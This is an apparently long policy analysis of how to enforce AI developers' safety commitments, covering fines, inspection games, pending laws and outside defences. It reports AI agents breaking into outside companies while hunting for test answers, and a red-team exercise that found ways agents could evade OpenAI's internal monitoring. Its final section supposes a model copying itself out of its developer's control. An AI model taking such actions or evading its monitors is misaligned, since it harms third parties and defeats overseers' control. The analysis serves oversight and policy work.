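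A missing public response does not prove that a company did nothing. It may have fixed the problem quietly, since describing a weakness in a filter helps people exploit similar weaknesses elsewhere. Or it may have already known about the problem and seen no reason to credit an outsider. So the 86% mostly measures how rarely outsiders can confirm a fix. Funders of evaluations should still worry about it, because they usually can't tell whether their money changed anything.

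A simple remedy is to require companies to respond to safety findings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which concerns private bodies that check developers' safety, proposes giving a company a defined opportunity to correct the problems these bodies find or dispute the findings with reasons. A panel of experts would assess technical disputes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the company publish which recommendations it will adopt, who is responsible and by when, followed by progress reports. This would work well with a careless developer, which may simply have lost track of a finding. An opportunistic developer could set a deadline and miss it, and then someone would need the authority to act.

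### The case against evaluation without authority

Some critics believe that evaluation does harm when nobody has the power to act on a breach. A company may currently release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, and evaluators use public or charitable money to look for that evidence. The critics think this shifts the burden of proof from the company to the public. The company can cite a Clean result in its safety report, and it decides for itself how to respond to a bad one. The critics also object that evaluation occupies talented people who might otherwise have campaigned for a law.

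Defenders of evaluation reply that the burden was already on the public, because a new product is generally legal until a legislature restricts it. A law that shifts the burden also needs people who can judge the companies' evidence. The US government already had an agency with chemists and inspectors each time Congress shifted the burden to drug manufacturers. In 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it also required proof that they worked.

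The reply is convincing about skills but less so about money and attention. A legislator can point to a voluntary evaluation as a reason to delay legislation, so a foundation that pays for evaluators should probably also pay for some work on laws that would give their findings legal consequences. Many campaigners want both. In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and dozens of allies asked for compulsory independent audits and binding safety standards set by the government instead of the companies (ARI, 2026).

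### When a fine deters

Suppose a company gains an amount G by breaking a promise, for example by launching a model without a promised test. It has a probability p of being caught and made to pay a fine F. On average the breach earns the company G − pF, so a company that cares only about money complies if

p × F ≥ G

Suppose the gain from a breach, G, is $50 million. The highest fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a company certain to be fined for one violation would still gain $49 million. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum fine is $900 million, which deters the breach once the probability of paying it, p, reaches 50/900, or about 5.6%.

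The legal maximum can overstate what a company should expect a breach to cost. If the authority notices one breach in five and wins half of its cases, p is 10%. If courts then impose a tenth of the maximum, F falls to $90 million and the average cost of the breach is $9 million. But a company that is caught may also lose customers, insurance cover or a lawsuit, and these losses count towards F.

Authorities may notice few breaches. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public knows about the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them. Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies, and Anthropic discovered this months later, when it searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. An inspector visiting during those months could easily have missed the break-ins too. Freedman and Hadfield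 support one of the federal bills, but this point doesn't depend on it.

The formula best describes an opportunistic developer. A careless developer doesn't decide to break its promise, so the prospect of a fine can only persuade it to check its work more thoroughly. A deceptive developer lowers p, the chance that it pays the fine. With a fine of $900 million and a 10% chance of paying, the breach costs $90 million on average and is unprofitable. If the company cuts that chance to 4% by hiding the evidence, the average cost falls to $36 million and the breach becomes profitable. Deterring a concealed breach would then take a fine of at least $1.25 billion, which is a reason to punish concealment separately and more heavily.

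With a yielding developer, G can suddenly grow. If a rival's launch makes the breach worth $1 billion, a fine of $900 million will not deter it even if the company is certain to pay. A power to withdraw the model helps here because the company then loses its gain as well as paying the fine. The condition becomes

p × (F + G) ≥ G

and the necessary probability is 1,000/1,900, or about 53%. That is still high, and it assumes that the authority acts before the company has collected most of the profit. But a withdrawal order also ends the danger, whereas a fine leaves the model in use.

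### Why a higher fine may not reduce breaches

So far p has been fixed, but a regulator can adjust how often it inspects in response to what companies do. In the inspection game, the company decides whether to break its promise and the regulator decides whether to inspect, each without seeing the other's choice. Assume that an inspection costs c and always finds a breach, and that finding one prevents harm worth h. Assume also that F > G and h > c.

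If the company could be sure of an inspection it would comply, and if it could be sure of none it would cheat, so in equilibrium each side has to be unpredictable. The company has no reason to prefer either course when G equals the inspection rate times F. The regulator has no reason to prefer either when c equals the breach rate times h. This gives

inspection rate = G / F

breach rate = c / h

The fine, F, does not appear in the second formula. With G at $50 million, F at $900 million, c at $1 million and h at $20 million, the regulator inspects 5.6% of the time and the company breaks its promise 5% of the time. Doubling the fine to $1.8 billion halves the inspection rate to 2.8%, but the company still breaks its promise 5% of the time. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this result in 1989.

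If breaches became rarer than 5%, inspections would no longer be worth their cost, so the regulator would cut back and the company would start cheating again. A higher fine therefore saves the regulator money without making anyone safer. Cheaper inspections do reduce breaches. If an inspection cost $500,000, the breach rate would be 2.5%. If inspections found only half of all breaches, both the breach rate and the inspection rate would double.

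Real regulators are less flexible than this. If a law fixes the inspection rate at 10%, a company that stands to gain $50 million will cheat if the fine is $400 million and comply if it is $600 million. Higher fines then deter cheating, as most people expect. A compulsory inspection schedule is therefore worth having even when recent inspections have found nothing and a finance ministry will want to cut it.

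If the harm from a frontier model is far greater than $20 million, as it could be, the formula predicts very few breaches. But h is the harm as the regulator weighs it. An agency pays for inspections from its own budget and suffers little of the harm from a disaster, so it may inspect as if h were small. Legislators can correct for this by fixing the inspection schedule or funding inspections separately from the agency's other work.

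### Powers in California, New York, Illinois and Europe

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Only the attorney general can seek fines for violations. The law does not require an outside audit or let the state block a release.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that because AI changes so fast, an early rule may entrench a bad policy and a late one may leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. The evidence should help legislators write better rules.

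This makes sense as a way to learn, but so far verification is less developed than trust. Each company writes its own framework, and the state can check whether the company follows it only if the state finds out what the company did. *Trust but Verify* itself concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for outside evaluation and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for going further, including baseline standards that it would set itself.

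The law has influenced other states. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has gone further on inspection. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, its SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance every year. An annual audit fixes the inspection rate in advance, which is the recommended strategy in the inspection game, although the company still picks its auditor.

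The European Union has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company for refusing access. The often-quoted maximum fine of 7% of turnover applies to banned uses of AI, not to these rules. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so their effect is still mostly expected rather than observed.

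The Commission's leverage comes from the European market. A company that wants to avoid a dispute can release its model in Europe later, or not at all. That leverage is weak if the danger comes from a model that a company uses only inside its offices in California, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

The table compares the fines, including those in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill. The last column shows how likely a fine would have to be to deter a company from a single violation worth $50 million to it.

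| Law or bill | Highest fine | Chance of paying needed |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Even 100% is too low |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Even 100% is too low |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 5.6% at a turnover of $30 billion |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | $1 million per violation per day | 50% if the violation lasts 100 days |

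A prosecutor could raise the American figures by counting many violations, since one skipped test might also lead to several false statements. But even if detection were certain, it would take 50 violations at the full Californian rate to cancel out the gain.

### Three bills in Congress

No American federal law yet gives anyone comparable authority over frontier developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

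| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer |
| Stage | Revised bill | Bill | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block, without binding federal safety standards | Approval before every release of an advanced model | Government safety standards and power to block |

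The FRONTIER Act has changed most. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors for the original. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version let the federal attorney general, and any state attorneys general who opted in, seek the daily fine. It also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders against an imminent catastrophic risk. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the enforcement powers but objected that the bill would override state safeguards. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with Trahan, has not formally joined it.

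A daily fine suits long-running breaches better than short ones. A company that leaves its model weights badly protected for a year could owe $365 million, but one that skips a two-week test before a launch might owe only $14 million, unless a court decides that the violation continues until someone runs the test.

*Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July bill shortened the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours, from 15 days in an earlier proposal. Three of the bill's four definitions of a critical safety incident required no harm. The paper objects that the government would learn a great deal but could act only on large events. It could not act when a company had repeatedly broken its own rules but nobody could yet show that a catastrophe was imminent. Most of the breaches on record so far are of this kind. An agency could deal with them through smaller measures, such as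 ordering a company to repeat a test or to stop using one model internally until it has fixed a fault.

Enforcement also needs enough staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the duties the July bill assigned to an office it hardly described: licensing the verification organisations, writing rules for their reports, reviewing incident reports, revising the thresholds for coverage, collecting fees and advising on emergency orders. If the office has too few people, the chance of catching a breach will be small, however large the fine.

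Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would bar companies from releasing an advanced model without approval, which reverses the burden of proof, as critics of voluntary evaluation want. This protects the public even when p is low, since the company has to go to the regulator. Licensing releases does less about models that a company uses only internally, and a slow regulator would delay reliable developers as much as unreliable ones.

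The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its evaluators would test models both before internal use and before release. Hashim and colleagues point out that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, could also require developers to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to maintain meaningful human oversight. With these powers, CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

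The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Liability helps with detection because a victim often notices the harm without an inspector, as Hugging Face did. It works poorly for the worst disasters, where the damage could exceed the value of everything the developer owns.

Beyer said in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text. Even if Congress passed the legislation quickly, most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once, so until the other measures started, the government could stop a model but would lack much of what it needs to decide when to do so.

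The wording of an emergency power matters. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* asks what evidence would trigger a shutdown, who could order it, and whether anyone has ever tested the procedure. If the trigger is vague, officials may hesitate during a real emergency because they fear losing in court, or they may declare an emergency because it is convenient.

Developers are trying to influence the outcome too. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the bill might make it legally harder than it is now to keep a dangerous model off the market. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that burdens it little. Someone judging a bill should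 therefore look at who could act under it and on what evidence, and give little weight to which companies support it.

### When rules crowd out goodwill

Compulsion can also make people less willing to do more than the minimum. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to another, the principal, who received two points for every point given. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum gift. Agents gave 17.5 points on average when principals required at least 10, and 23 when principals could have set that minimum but chose not to.

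Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) later repeated parts of the experiment with 476 participants. They mostly found smaller losses of goodwill, usually too small to outweigh the benefit of the minimum.

Small fines can have a similar effect. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that started fining parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents seem to have started seeing lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff.

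Unlike students or parents, frontier developers have investors, who would probably object if the company gave up $50 million out of courtesy. But developers' safety staff do much that no law requires, including admitting mistakes that outsiders would never have found. A fine of $1 million may be the worst size, because it is too small to deter a breach but large enough to make a breach seem like something the company can pay for. An order to repeat the test or withdraw the model avoids this problem, because the company cannot pay to ignore it.

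A regulator can protect voluntary disclosure by charging less for it. Suppose a company discovers its own breach. If it says nothing, it expects to pay p × F on average. If it reports the breach, it pays a reduced fine of r × F, where r is the fraction of the full fine that remains. It has a financial reason to report only if

r ≤ p

If a company that hides a breach has a 10% chance of paying the full fine, the discount for reporting it must be at least 90%. At exactly 90%, the company expects to pay as much as it would have by hiding the breach, so deterrence is no weaker, and the regulator also learns about the danger. With a separate penalty for concealment, a smaller discount would be enough.

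### When the government misuses its power

A government may use its power to punish developers that break their promises against those that keep them. Anthropic asked the US Department of Defense for assurances that it would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

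In August 2026 a federal court in California held that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that the company had asked for a rehearing. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

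The government reasonably wants to know that a supplier cannot change or disable the army's equipment during a war, and it is free to buy from someone else. But a designation does more than end a contract, because it marks the company as a danger to others who work with the government. Other developers will have noticed what happened to Anthropic when it insisted on two limits. A developer more willing to yield might have dropped them under pressure from the government, which is supposed to hold developers to their word.

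Governments should still have some power over AI safety. The Pentagon used existing security law, so Anthropic would have faced the same designation even if no AI safety law had ever been proposed. The case is better evidence about how to write new laws. An official who can block any model that seems "unacceptably dangerous" could threaten to block one whose maker refuses a military contract. A licensing system gives that official a chance to make this threat at every release, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

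The law can use safeguards familiar from other fields. It can specify what evidence justifies an order, require written reasons, make the order expire within weeks unless a court renews it, and bar departments that buy AI from making the decision. Publishing the reasons, with dangerous details removed, would let evaluators say whether they agreed. These rules would slow a regulator down, so an emergency order should take effect immediately and go to a judge within days.

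The opposite abuse, declining to enforce the rules, is harder to see. A government might do this because it favours a company or wants its models quickly, and courts rarely force a prosecutor to bring a case. More than one authority should therefore be able to act. The July version of the FRONTIER Act partly addressed this by letting state attorneys general seek penalties alongside the US Attorney General. State laws also help, as long as Congress leaves them in force. But a reliable developer may then have to satisfy several regulators with different demands, and shared reporting forms would remove only part of that burden.

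## Separating investments that need the developers' goodwill from those that need none

Even if Congress passes the strongest of its AI bills, most of that bill's measures won't take effect until 18 months later. Until then, a funder can pay for work done through the developers, such as improving their internal monitoring, or for work that doesn't involve them, such as repairing a hospital's software. Working through a developer often achieves more if the company keeps its word, but the repaired software protects patients either way.

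The table compares five investments that need goodwill.

| Investment | With a reliable developer | With an opportunistic developer | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own rules and monitoring | Staff can stop a dangerous action as it happens | Whatever costs the company little | Outsiders relax |
| Voluntary government testing | Up to 30 days to test a model and prepare for it | Brief or selective access | The company cites a test that nobody else can examine |
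| An antitrust waiver | A slowdown that no company would start alone | A slowdown that the company pretends to join | Honest rivals fall behind |
| Safety research for developers to adopt | Safer models | Methods that also improve the product | A risky model becomes easier to sell |
| Backing one trusted developer | A careful company gains influence | A careless rival gains a stronger competitor that is no more careful | Nobody can take the support back |

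### Developers' own rules and monitoring

A developer's staff can read an AI agent's log while the agent is working and stop the agent within seconds, whereas an outside auditor usually sees the log later, if at all. Improving monitoring at a reliable developer is therefore probably among the best safety investments, and a careless developer may gain even more from it.

Outsiders can help developers monitor their AI agents. Two researchers, from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI was using in July 2026 to monitor its internal agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that they found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI now says it monitors every such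 run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The company may have planned this change anyway, but few other investments could have contributed to so much in three weeks.

No law requires OpenAI to keep the new monitoring. An opportunistic developer would fix the gaps that were easy to close and leave the rest, because its own managers decide what the system covers. It could also weaken its written framework, as several companies have done.

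The White House accord leaves companies similar leeway, even with the deadlines added in December. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the external auditors to finish, and that each company must only "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee that reviews its compliance. A company could meet every deadline without changing how it builds a model.

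Such measures do harm when they reassure people who would otherwise have acted. In an invented example, a safety programme yields 8 points if the developer keeps its word and 1 point if it doesn't. The programme also has a 30% chance of persuading legislators to drop an inspection law, which would have been worth 20 points after a breach and nothing otherwise. After a breach, the programme's payoff is 1 − 0.3 × 20 = −5. With p as the chance that the developer keeps its word, the programme is worth having only if

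8p − 5(1 − p) > 0

which requires p to be above 5/13, or about 38%. If the programme had only a 10% chance of stopping the law, p would need to be above just 11%. A funder can reduce the danger by stating publicly what the programme does not cover.

### Voluntary testing under the June 2026 order

President Trump set up voluntary government testing of AI models in an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model is good enough at hacking to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer also works with the government to choose those partners, so that companies running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences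 early. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

This arrangement works well with a reliable developer. A water company that has the model a few weeks before criminals do can find and repair some of the weaknesses they would have used. But 30 days is a maximum and the order sets no minimum, so an opportunistic developer could offer only a weekend. The tests also cover only hacking, so a model that was dangerous because of its knowledge of biology might never qualify.

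The tests do not cover open-weight models for now, according to attendees of an August White House meeting cited in Gao (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Anyone can download and modify these models, and their developers cannot recall them after release.

The testing is less voluntary than it looks. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, effectively taking them off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before they returned. Gao adds that OpenAI had to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that officials approved individually. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's CSET, told Gao that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a threat to national security.

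An opportunistic developer may therefore cooperate more than the order's wording suggests, because officials are paying attention and can use powers that Congress granted for other purposes. That pressure disappears if officials lose interest or want a particular model quickly.

The secrecy of the arrangement makes false reassurance more likely. The administration shared the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It also would not disclose when companies would start using the framework, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). A company can truthfully say that the government examined its model, but its customers can't find out what the examination covered or how the model performed.

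There is good reason to keep some of this secret, because a published hacking test would help people train models to pass it, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules about who takes part. In a September letter with 27 other groups, ARI (2026) warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench them and help them capture their regulator. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar concern from other critics, that Washington might be deciding who gets a head start. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but officials then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

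It is also unclear who has the staff and independence to do the testing. The order assigns the classified tests to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The Brennan Center says CISA has lost a third of its staff. CAISI, at the Commerce Department, has its own voluntary agreements with developers, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that no statute sets out its duties.

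That has left CAISI exposed to political pressure. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the centre in June to pause its public reports on models. In an August letter, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked why the White House had reportedly removed two of the centre's leaders (Khanna, 2026). By November the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A tester in this position may still produce sound results, but a funder should not count on it to publish unfavourable ones.

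A foreign tester needs the goodwill of the developer's government as well as the developer's, so it can lose access even when the developer might have been willing to grant it. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model to Britain's AI Security Institute. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release. It reversed that request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

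### Letting rivals agree to slow down

Many people in the industry want AI development to slow down but doubt that one company can make that happen. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to support an international way to slow development. One obstacle is antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding. With an antitrust waiver, the authorities would promise not to treat a safety agreement as a cartel, which would cost taxpayers almost nothing.

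Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever the reasons for it. A joint pause looks like such an agreement. Courts might make an exception for a catastrophic risk, but the Supreme Court has rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered public safety.

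The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and notifies the others. The others then pause work on similar models until someone has found a way to make them safe. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small, but the likely effect is small too. The risk is high if they all sign a contract to pause, and somewhere in between if they sign separate contracts with a shared auditor.

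Felstead's most important point is that the mechanisms that make a pause work also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. Companies need to notify one another, check compliance and punish defectors, and all of this leaves evidence. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over much less coordination than that. The plaintiffs treat the leaders' public support for a slowdown as an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

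Federal officials can't remove this antitrust risk by promising not to prosecute, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue. Those officials have not been encouraging either. Omeed Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned in April against companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration" (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). Congress could protect the companies more fully by making the pause a legal requirement, because companies that pause to obey a law are not conspiring.

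If all the developers are reliable, a waiver could produce a slowdown that none of them would start alone. But this depends on every developer keeping to the agreement. If six developers each had an independent 90% chance of keeping to a pause, the chance that all six would do so is 0.9^6, or about 53%. At 80% each, it falls to 26%. A company that secretly kept training would gain an advantage over the rivals that had stopped, so a waiver without independent checks on compute could benefit the developer that most needed slowing down.

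A funder could start by supporting legal protection for milder forms of cooperation, such as the joint safety testing and information sharing described in Felstead (2025), *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. If one company cheats on joint testing, the others still keep what they learned. But companies could use safety meetings to discuss prices or agree on rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Felstead opposes a general exemption from antitrust law and wants a narrow one with conditions.

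### Research that a developer must choose to adopt

Suppose a foundation pays a university to develop a better way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. A reliable developer will adopt the method if it works. A yielding developer may skip it before an urgent launch, and an opportunistic one will use it if it improves the product or a large customer asks for it. In Casper's study, developers publicly described fixes for few of the significant problems with their own models, and they have even less reason to adopt a general method that slows them down.

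Safety research can also help a company sell a model that it should have held back. If a method makes a model follow instructions more reliably, businesses will trust the model with more work, even though it may still be dangerous in ways the method doesn't address. This is a reason to ask who benefits first, but not a reason to stop funding such research, because unreliable models do harm too.

If a developer refuses to use a safety method, a funder can still keep much of the method's value by insisting on open publication. Auditors can then use the method in their own tests, a regulator can make it compulsory, and a more careful developer can adopt it. A tool that the funder builds privately for one company has none of these uses if the company drops it. Some findings would help attackers, so the researchers may need to give those to a trusted institute first.

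### Backing the developer that seems most trustworthy

A government can award contracts to the most trusted developer, and a foundation can invest in it or encourage talented people to work there. A careful company at the frontier can study the newest models, show that precautions are affordable and argue for regulation with some authority. If the company is reliable and stays that way, supporting it may achieve more than anything else on the list.

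But the funder has to be right about the company for years. If a company has an 85% chance each year of remaining reliable, the chance that it is still reliable after five years is about 44%. By then it may have used the money to train models and hire staff, which no one can reverse. If the company turns opportunistic, the funder will have helped make it more powerful.

Another difficulty, which Felstead describes, is that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. A funder who accepts that reasoning from one company can accelerate the race it wanted that company to make safer. Short contracts with compulsory audits reduce the damage if the funder makes a mistake, as long as it is willing to leave when the company breaks the contract.

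### The case for using goodwill while it lasts

A funder can still work with developers. The administration drew up its testing framework in about 60 days, far faster than Congress is likely to pass a comparable law. If a dangerous model appears before such a law passes, the developer's employees may be the only people able to recognise the danger and stop the model in time. Refusing to help them because their company might later break its word would make a bad outcome more likely.

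Many of these investments are also small. Three weeks of expert help is probably worthwhile if it improves a large developer's monitoring for even one year. But it would be a mistake to assume the improvement will last, or to give up an inspection law in exchange for it.

### Defences that work without any developer

The strongest recent evidence for outside defences comes from cybersecurity. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, the centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The centre can't count attacks that nobody noticed, so the true share of preventable attacks may be lower.

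Many of the attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access. These attacks would still have happened even if frontier developers had kept most of their promises. A hospital that installs updates and limits what each account can do is safer whichever model the attacker uses.

The Hugging Face attack supports the same conclusion, because the victim's ordinary security worked when the developer's monitoring had failed. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, and had already reported it to law enforcement (Fortune, 2026).

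Repairing software flaws is harder than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites a count by the security firm VulnCheck from Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. The ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. About 4% were therefore recorded as fixed, although maintainers may have fixed more without anyone updating the ledger. Much of this software depends on a few volunteers, so a funder would probably do more good by paying people to write and test repairs than by paying for another search.

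The June order created a clearinghouse to coordinate this work. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are to confirm which flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and help distribute the repairs. Under the order, CISA is also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. But the Brennan Center reports that the White House proposed cutting CISA's budget by a further $700 million. Even defences that don't depend on developers may depend on continued government funding.

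Safety investments can also depend on developers in less obvious ways. The clearinghouse relies on voluntary help from the AI industry, and defenders often use a frontier model to search for flaws, even though its developer could withdraw it. Defenders should make sure they can switch to a downloaded model, even if it is less capable.

Someone who uses AI to plan a biological weapon may still need to order DNA from a company that makes it. The company can screen the order by comparing it with sequences from dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. Screening works whether the plan came from a frontier model, an open model or a textbook. But an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen, so screening is much more useful when the law requires it of every supplier than when most of them volunteer. An attacker might also split an order between suppliers, who can catch this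 only by sharing information.

If prevention fails, detecting an outbreak early leaves more time to respond. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar pathogens in sewage and patient samples. When infections double every four days, an outbreak found 12 days earlier is one-eighth of the size. The same laboratories would detect natural epidemics, so the investment is close to "no regrets" in the original climate-policy sense. It could be worth its cost even if AI never contributed to an outbreak.

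### Why nobody pays for the response

Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam argues in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (March 2026) that AI policy puts too little effort into responding when prevention fails. Mengesha accepts that prevention is more valuable overall, but argues that extra preparation would probably achieve more than extra prevention, because even very reliable prevention will sometimes fail and few people have prepared for that.

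The shortage has an economic cause. Suppose a shared emergency centre would cost $10 million a year and save each of ten organisations $2 million. Together they would save $20 million, but none would build it alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. Developers also have reasons to keep their plans vague. A company that has published the exact point at which it will shut down a model has less room to bargain with regulators or respond to a rival.

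Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they didn't know how much money was needed, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and would all have preferred to cooperate. AI developers likewise don't know where the danger begins or what their rivals will do when they reach it.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run:

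1. An independent panel writes scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory.
2. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. The authority compares the plans and looks for gaps or conflicts.
4. Drills and real incidents show which scenarios and plans need revising.

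Comparing plans is the most useful part because it can reveal conflicts before an emergency. A hospital's plan might assume that its cloud provider will keep its systems running, while the provider plans to shut them down during the same attack. Other fields already have similar arrangements. Countries must report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear agencies share a scale for describing accidents.

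The registry would still depend partly on developers' goodwill, because a developer could file an impressive plan that it had no intention of following. Mengesha acknowledges this risk and suggests that companies post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act. If carrying out the plan would cost a developer $50 million and the authority could prove half of all failures, the bond would have to be at least $100 million. Unannounced drills might be easier to introduce than a bond. Even if every developer filed a worthless plan, the hospitals, cloud providers and agencies would know more about one another's plans.

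Mengesha also warns that officials might mistake filed plans for real preparation, or that companies might persuade the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. A small version would need only some scenarios, a few willing organisations, a reviewer and regular exercises. A foundation could pay for that in one region before any national authority exists.

### What outside defences can't stop

Outside defences work best against accidents and people who misuse a model, and much less well against a model that escapes its developer's control. Hugging Face contained the agents that attacked it, but those agents were looking for the answers to a test, and Hugging Face is a technology company that was able to detect them. A more capable model that had copied itself to rented computers could try thousands of weaker targets. It could also earn money and hire people without exploiting any software flaw.

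Mengesha notes that current safety frameworks have no clear response to a model that has copied itself out of a company but has not managed to improve itself. A registry could at least settle in advance which cloud providers would look for the model and who could order them to switch it off. That would not help much if the model had found computers those providers don't control.

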